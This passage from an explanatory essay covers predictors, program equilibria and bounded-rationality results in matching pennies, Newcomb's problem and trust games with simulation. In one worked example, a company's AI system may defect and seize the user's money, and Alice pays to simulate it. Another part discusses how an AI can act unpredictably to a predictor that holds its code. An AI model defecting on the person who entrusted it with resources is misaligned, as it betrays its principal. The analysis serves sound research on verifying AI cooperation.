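### Simulations that stop at random

It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run each other instead of proving things about each other. The simplest such program, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if that program cooperates in the simulation.

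If two such programs meet, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on. The chain ends when one of the programs cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain then cooperates too. At ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. If each program takes the predictor ten steps to run, a predictor with 1,000 steps can handle a chain of 100 programs, and only about 0.6 per cent of chains are longer. This works only if the agent's program takes few steps to run. If the program used its million steps on every run, the predictor couldn't finish even one simulation.

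With Critch's payoffs, a program that always defects against this one gets 1.10 on average (3 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise), while a program that cooperates gets 2. In Newcomb's problem, suppose a predictor fills the opaque box unconditionally with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. It would pay a committed one-boxer $1,000,000 and a committed two-boxer $51,000 on average.

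The method breaks down with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below a half, so the process may never end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If player 2 defects in a simulation, the program running it can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, and therefore which of them to punish.

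Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program decide at the start how deep its simulations will go. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.77, 0.02, the count is 3. The program then simulates every program, including itself, at counts of 0, 1 and 2, by leaving the first three, two or one numbers out of their input. A program whose count is 0 makes its opening move without simulating anything. The result is like a repeated game in which each program responds to the earlier rounds. A simulated program's sequence looks like any other, so the program can't detect the simulation and cooperate there while defecting in the real game.

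Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs stop with probability 1, even if they use different values of ε. With shared random numbers, the programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. This nearly matches what Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 for programs that check whether the other program's code is identical to a given text.

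Without shared random numbers, the new programs achieve more equilibria than the 2019 ones but not all of Tennenholtz's, and there is a proof that no simulation-based program of the kind considered can achieve them all. A comparable result does hold for games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's action. It is still unknown which equilibria are possible in other games.

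For small ε, the expected running time is infinite even though every run ends. If two programs reuse no results, a program with a count of T leads to 3ᵀ runs, including its own. That is 27 runs for a count of 3 and about 3.5 billion for a count of 20. At ε = 0.05, more than a third of counts are at least 20. A weak predictor would therefore need a larger ε, a way to reuse results, or a game in which the simpler two-player program is enough.

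### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | What the agent must know about the predictor | What the predictor must be able to compute | What its authors have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal step (Nesov) | That it expects one-boxing only if it has a proof | A proof about an agent that decides early | Not that both sides one-box |
| Probabilities for axioms | How likely its axioms are to be consistent | The agent's early decision | Nothing that guarantees one-boxing |
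| Policy selection (Demski) | That its budget exceeds f(n) | The inductor to stage f(n), and what the chosen policy does | Informal arguments about behaviour in the limit |
| Late knowledge with early estimates (Nisan) | The budget of the weakest predictor, and which facts matter | The inductor to stage k | A theorem that its author found to be flawed |
| Short proofs (Critch) | Its program | A proof about the agent's program, with a budget above a threshold | Cooperation between any two fair agents above the threshold |
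| Random stopping (Cooper and colleagues) | Its program, and how to run it | Repeated runs of the agent's program | That the programs stop, and which payoffs they can reach with shared random numbers |

The last two approaches have the strongest proofs, but they assume that both sides already run suitable programs. The first four are attempts to show how an agent that wants as much money as possible could come to one-box by its own reasoning, but none has a complete proof that the agent will.

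An agent doesn't always gain by being predictable. In matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to differ loses if the other player can predict its choice. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* suggested that the agent should choose early which predictions to make easy and which to make hard. If the agent's policy is to choose using a random source that its opponent can't read, the opponent can't predict the choice even if it predicts the policy.

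## Predictors that are opponents: where extra computing power helps

An agent can gain by being easy to predict in Newcomb's problem, but not in matching pennies, a zero-sum game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent and the predictor each pick 0 or 1. The predictor wins $1 from the agent if the bits match and loses $1 to the agent if they differ.

In matching pennies, an agent that can run the predictor's whole program before it picks, as in ASP, learns the predictor's bit, picks the other one and wins $1. The predictor loses even if it knows the agent will do this, because the agent can beat either bit. In ASP, a predictor that knows this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent doesn't get the million. The predictor's only defence in matching pennies is to pick its bit with a random source that the agent can't read, and then both sides break even on average.

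Treating the prediction as exogenous also does less harm in matching pennies than in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues point out that if the opponent in a zero-sum game sees the agent's policy and plays a best reply, a policy can be ratifiable only if it has the best possible worst case. In matching pennies, the only such policy is to pick each bit with probability 1/2. So an agent that holds the prediction fixed can settle only on the best policy, as in Death in Damascus.

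### A cycle of eight bits

An agent can hold its own against a weaker predictor without running it. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor guesses its next bit from its last two. Such a predictor has a fixed guess for each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 16 of them. If the agent knew which one it faced, it could win every round. If it doesn't know, it can still break even by cycling through

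0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1

over and over. In this cycle, each pair of bits occurs twice, and is followed once by 0 and once by 1. The pair 00, for example, is followed by 0 at the start of the cycle and by 1 a step later. Whatever the predictor guesses after a pair, it is right once and wrong once, so every one of the 16 predictors is right exactly four times in eight.

The agent has to remember three bits to produce the cycle, one more than the predictor remembers. Each string of three bits occurs only once in the cycle, so a predictor that knows the cycle and also remembers three bits is right every time.

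Suppose the agent uses the same bits in a repeated Newcomb's problem, where 1 means one-boxing and 0 means two-boxing. Suppose also that the two-bit predictor fills the opaque box after two of the four possible pairs, including 11.

| Agent's choices | Predictor remembers | Correct guesses in 8 rounds | Average in matching pennies | Average in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00010111, repeated | Two bits | 4 | $0 | $500,500 |
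| 00010111, repeated | Three bits, and knows the cycle | 8 | −$1 | $500,500 |
| Always 1 | Two bits | 8 | −$1 | $1,000,000 |

With the two-bit predictor, the cycling agent finds the box full in four rounds of every eight and takes the extra $1,000 in four rounds, for a total of $4,004,000, or $500,500 a round. The three-bit predictor fills the box in exactly the four rounds in which the agent one-boxes, and the total is the same. So the agent loses money because it two-boxes half the time, and being predicted correctly doesn't make up for that. To do well in Newcomb's problem, an agent has to be predictable and also one-box, which requires no memory.

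The method works against a predictor with a fixed memory of any size. If the predictor remembers k bits, there is always a de Bruijn sequence, a cycle of 2ᵏ⁺¹ bits in which each string of k bits is followed once by 0 and once by 1. For a predictor that remembers ten bits, the cycle has 2,048 bits, and the agent has to remember eleven bits.

### Sequences that look random to a weaker machine

An advantage in running time can work the same way. A sequence is pseudorandom for a machine if a calculation determines every bit but the machine can't find any pattern in the sequence in the time it has. A faster machine may be able to calculate the same bits.

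*Logical Induction* (2016), the paper that defined logical inductors, proves a theorem about how they price such sequences. In one of its examples, the nth sentence states that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the nth value of the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. Each sentence is true or false, but the function grows so fast that checking them soon becomes infeasible. The theorem applies if the share of true sentences tends to some number p, both in the whole sequence and in every selection that an efficient program could make using the market's prices. The inductor's price for the nth sentence at stage n then approaches p, which is 10 per cent here if these digits are really as hard to predict as they seem. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy every sentence and make an average of 2 cents on each. The theorem doesn't limit how long the inductor takes to reach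 the right price.

Suppose an agent with more time than the inductor has at stage n uses such a calculation to pick its nth bit, and that half the bits are 1. The inductor's probability for a 1 then approaches 50 per cent, so a predictor that relies on it is right half the time, and the agent breaks even without using a coin. Bell and colleagues think AI systems are in a similar situation, since they can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with their source code can predict the probabilities of their actions.

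However, the agent needs a new calculation for each round. *Logical Induction* describes a sequence in which one hard-to-compute digit determines whether the first sentence is true, a second determines the next 10, a third the next 100 and a fourth the next 1,000. Before any of the answers are known, 50 per cent is the right probability for each sentence. If an agent chose its bits this way, a predictor that always guessed a repeat of the last bit would make at most four mistakes in 1,111 rounds.

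An agent that can run the inductor itself can do better than break even. It could read the inductor's price for "the agent picks 1", then pick 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. Like the sentence E that triggers predictable experiments, this sentence depends on its own price, which therefore stays close to 50 cents. *Logical Induction* makes such a price possible by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their orders. But a predictor that guessed 1 when the price was 50 cents or more and 0 when it was lower would lose every round.

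A deterministic agent can't protect itself from a predictor that can run it. Scott Garrabrant, in a comment on *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014), imagines a predictor that simulates him and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it expects him not to pick. If he is deterministic, he never gets the dollar. If he chooses by flipping a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, he gets it half the time. The coin must also be his own, because shared randomness may not help. Garrabrant also considers two identical copies of a person who each choose A or B and win only if they choose differently. They win half the time if their randomness is independent, but never if they always get the same random result.

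A deterministic agent therefore doesn't need outside randomness if the predictor lacks the time to repeat the agent's calculation or lacks one of its inputs, such as a secret seed. Otherwise, the agent needs a random source that the predictor can't copy.

### How much memory it takes to exploit a player

The three-bit predictor won every round because it knew the agent's cycle. If the agent picks a cycle in secret, the predictor has to work out which one it is, and this can take far more memory than the agent uses.

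Game theorists have studied when extra computing power helps by modelling players as finite automata. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Each player picks an automaton, possibly at random, and the two automata play each other forever. The question is how many states m the stronger player needs to profit from an opponent limited to n states.

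Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that the predictor's advantage disappears in the limit if (ln m)/n tends to zero as n grows. In matching pennies, both players then break even in the long run. This covers every case where m is a polynomial in n, so the advantage disappears even if the predictor has a million times as many states as the agent, or n³ states.

His proof has the weaker player flip a coin n times before the game and repeat the resulting string for ever. If n is 1,000, any fixed way of guessing the string has at most about two chances in a billion of getting at least 60 per cent of the bits right. The stronger player can carry information from one pass through the string to the next only in its current state. An automaton with a million states can therefore start a pass in at most a million ways, and the probability that any of them gets at least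 60 per cent right is at most about 0.002.

Ben-Porath notes that Lehrer found the same condition for players who can recall only the last n and m rounds, respectively. This fits the bit cycles above, because a player who recalls 20 rounds can follow a cycle of more than a million bits, and an opponent who recalls a few hundred rounds no longer remembers the start of the cycle when it repeats.

With enough states, the stronger player can win almost every round. Ben-Porath describes an automaton that goes through a list of all the automata its opponent might be using. It plays to beat the first one and moves on to another candidate whenever it loses a round. For matching pennies against an opponent with n states, *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives the size of this automaton as n²ⁿ⁺² · 2ⁿ states, or about 10²⁵ for n = 10.

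Makarov's own automaton needs only 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n states. He noticed that once the predictor has the right hypothesis, its opponent loses every round, so the predictor needs hypotheses only about what the opponent does after a loss. This leaves far fewer possibilities to check. After a wrong guess, however, the predictor can no longer track which state its opponent is in. Makarov therefore gives the automaton many copies of each hypothesis in a random order, and proves that with some order it beats every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds. For n = 10, his construction takes fewer than a billion states.

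He also proves that about 2ⁿ states are necessary. When n = 10, for example, an automaton can repeat any string of ten bits for as long as it keeps losing, and to beat it the predictor has to go round a cycle of states that produces the same string. If rotations count as one string and repetitions of shorter strings are left out, there are 99 such strings. Each needs its own cycle of at least ten states, so the predictor needs at least 990 states.

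Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact condition for all zero-sum games. If the players have |I| and |J| actions to choose from, the stronger player can in the limit do as well as if it knew every move in advance, whatever the payoffs, if and only if

lim inf (log m)/n ≥ min(log |I|, log |J|).

In matching pennies, each player has two actions, so the threshold is about 2ⁿ. The predictor's average winnings change only slightly around this threshold. With about 1.999ⁿ states, it falls slightly short of winning every round, and with more than 2.001ⁿ, its average winnings approach the full dollar.

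Their argument also puts a limit on how well smaller predictors can do. An automaton with 2ⁿᐟ² states can store n/2 bits of information, or half a bit for each bit in a string of length n. With half a bit of information about each coin flip, a predictor can guess at most about 89 per cent of the flips correctly. Neyman and Spencer leave open how much a predictor of this intermediate size can win.

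The stronger player also needs enough rounds to learn how its opponent plays. Suppose it has unlimited memory and keeps a list of all the n-state automata that fit the play so far. Each round, it guesses the bit that most of them would pick. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so against a ten-state automaton it makes at most 79 mistakes. This bound grows roughly in proportion to n log n. Neyman and Spencer cite a result from *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000), by Neyman and Okada, that a player with enough memory does as well as a clairvoyant if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. They also report Neyman's conjecture that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than this, even unlimited memory gives no advantage in the limit.

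### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, considered repeated games between a player with no limit on its strategies and one that must use a finite automaton. In zero-sum games, the unlimited player can hold its opponent to the payoff the opponent could guarantee itself if its moves were known, however large its automaton is. In matching pennies, the automaton therefore loses its dollar in almost every round.

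In other games, the weaker player can do better than the stronger one. Gilboa and Samet require the automaton to be connected, meaning that play can lead from any of its states to any other, so the stronger player can experiment without doing permanent damage. They show that the stronger player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever connected automaton it faces. But the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger.

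For example, suppose two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with Critch's payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0). As long as the stronger player cooperates, the weaker player's automaton repeats a cycle in which it cooperates for six rounds and then defects for four. If the stronger player defects, the automaton defects until it has seen ten cooperative moves in a row, then restarts the cycle.

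The stronger player works all this out and looks for its best reply. If it always defects, it gets 1 a round. If it always cooperates, it gets 2 in six of every ten rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of 1.2. An occasional defection gains it about 1 but then leaves it with no payoff for ten rounds. It therefore always cooperates, and the weaker player averages 2.4.

Like the UDT agent in the number game, the stronger player treats the other side's program as fixed and gives the best reply to it. This is harmless in matching pennies, because no program the weaker player could choose has a best reply that favors the weaker player. In a game where both can gain, the weaker player can choose the program that makes the stronger player's best reply most favorable to the weaker player.

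### Paying to simulate the other player

A player might be able to run an opponent's program instead of learning it by playing against it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn the other's move before choosing the best reply. The simulated player can't tell whether a simulation has taken place.

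In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything, including the profit, for a gain of $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect and keeps her money. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to have a programmer simulate the system. In one of the equilibria:

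- Bobble's system defects with probability 0.07, so trusting it blindly costs Alice an extra $7,000 on average, exactly the price of a simulation.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. A defecting system therefore gets $150,000 one time in six, which is worth the same $25,000 as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They also assume that when the simulator is indifferent between options, the choice doesn't matter to the other player. They compare Newcomb's problem to a trust game with simulation, except that its predictor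 follows a fixed rule, whereas Alice decides whether to pay for a simulation.

In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain from simulation. In one example, a player wins a dollar by guessing the other player's number and loses a dollar otherwise. With ten numbers to choose from, the guesser loses 80 cents on average without simulating and wins a dollar by simulating, so it would pay up to $1.80 to simulate.

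Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. In the game below, each cell gives the simulator's payoff and then the other player's.

| | Other player picks L | Other player picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with L whatever the simulator picks, so the simulator picks D and gets 2. If the other player knows that the simulator will see its move, L leads to D and gives it 1, while R leads to U and gives it 2. It therefore picks R, and the simulator gets only 1. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and if the simulator gets a reward for simulating, it becomes the only equilibrium. As in ASP, the player who can see the other's move ends up worse off because the other player takes this into account.

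Cheap simulation can hurt both players when cooperation requires a secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a business that would earn each of two partners 100. One partner protects the money with a four-letter password. The other has no hope of guessing it, and a wrong guess means prison. If the second partner could simulate the first cheaply, she would learn the password and steal the money, so the first partner wouldn't join the business. In another of their games, players cooperate only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive, because one player would be exploited if the other always simulated, and the other would be exploited if it never simulated.

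In these games, only one side can simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies games in which all the players run simulations together, including simulations within simulations, and shows that this is equivalent to repeating the original game infinitely with discounting.

### Simulations that reveal only the odds

The simulator in these examples is like an action reader, since it learns what the other player will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a policy reader, which learns only the probability of each move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, using a random source that nobody can predict, simulating it reveals nothing useful. But if its owner picks at random from three robots that each always play a different move, simulating the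 one he sends reveals the move.

Unpredictable randomness protects the robot in rock-paper-scissors but prevents cooperation in a simple trust game. Suppose Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, each gain $20,000 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates, while she loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. Bob can send a robot that cooperates with probability 5/6. Alice then gains nothing on average by trusting it, but she has no better option once she has paid for the simulation. Since she can't recover that cost, she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she doesn't trust the robot. The researchers prove that this kind of simulation never makes both players better off when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own.

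Simulating the robot can help Alice if she has the option of trusting it with less. Suppose partial trust pays each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and transfers $25,000 from Alice to Bob if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust. Partial trust is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to let the rate fall below that. At that rate, trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice. With a simulation cost of $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the robot that cooperates about 88 per cent of the time with probability 92 per cent, and one that always defects with probability 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She gains about $3,400 on average, and Bob about $17,200.

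Unpredictable randomness can also make cooperation possible where a full simulation would prevent it, as the researchers prove for some games in which the simulated player needs privacy. In the example of the business with the password, one partner can have a robot draw the four letters at random and let the other partner simulate the robot, because the other partner learns only that every password is equally likely.
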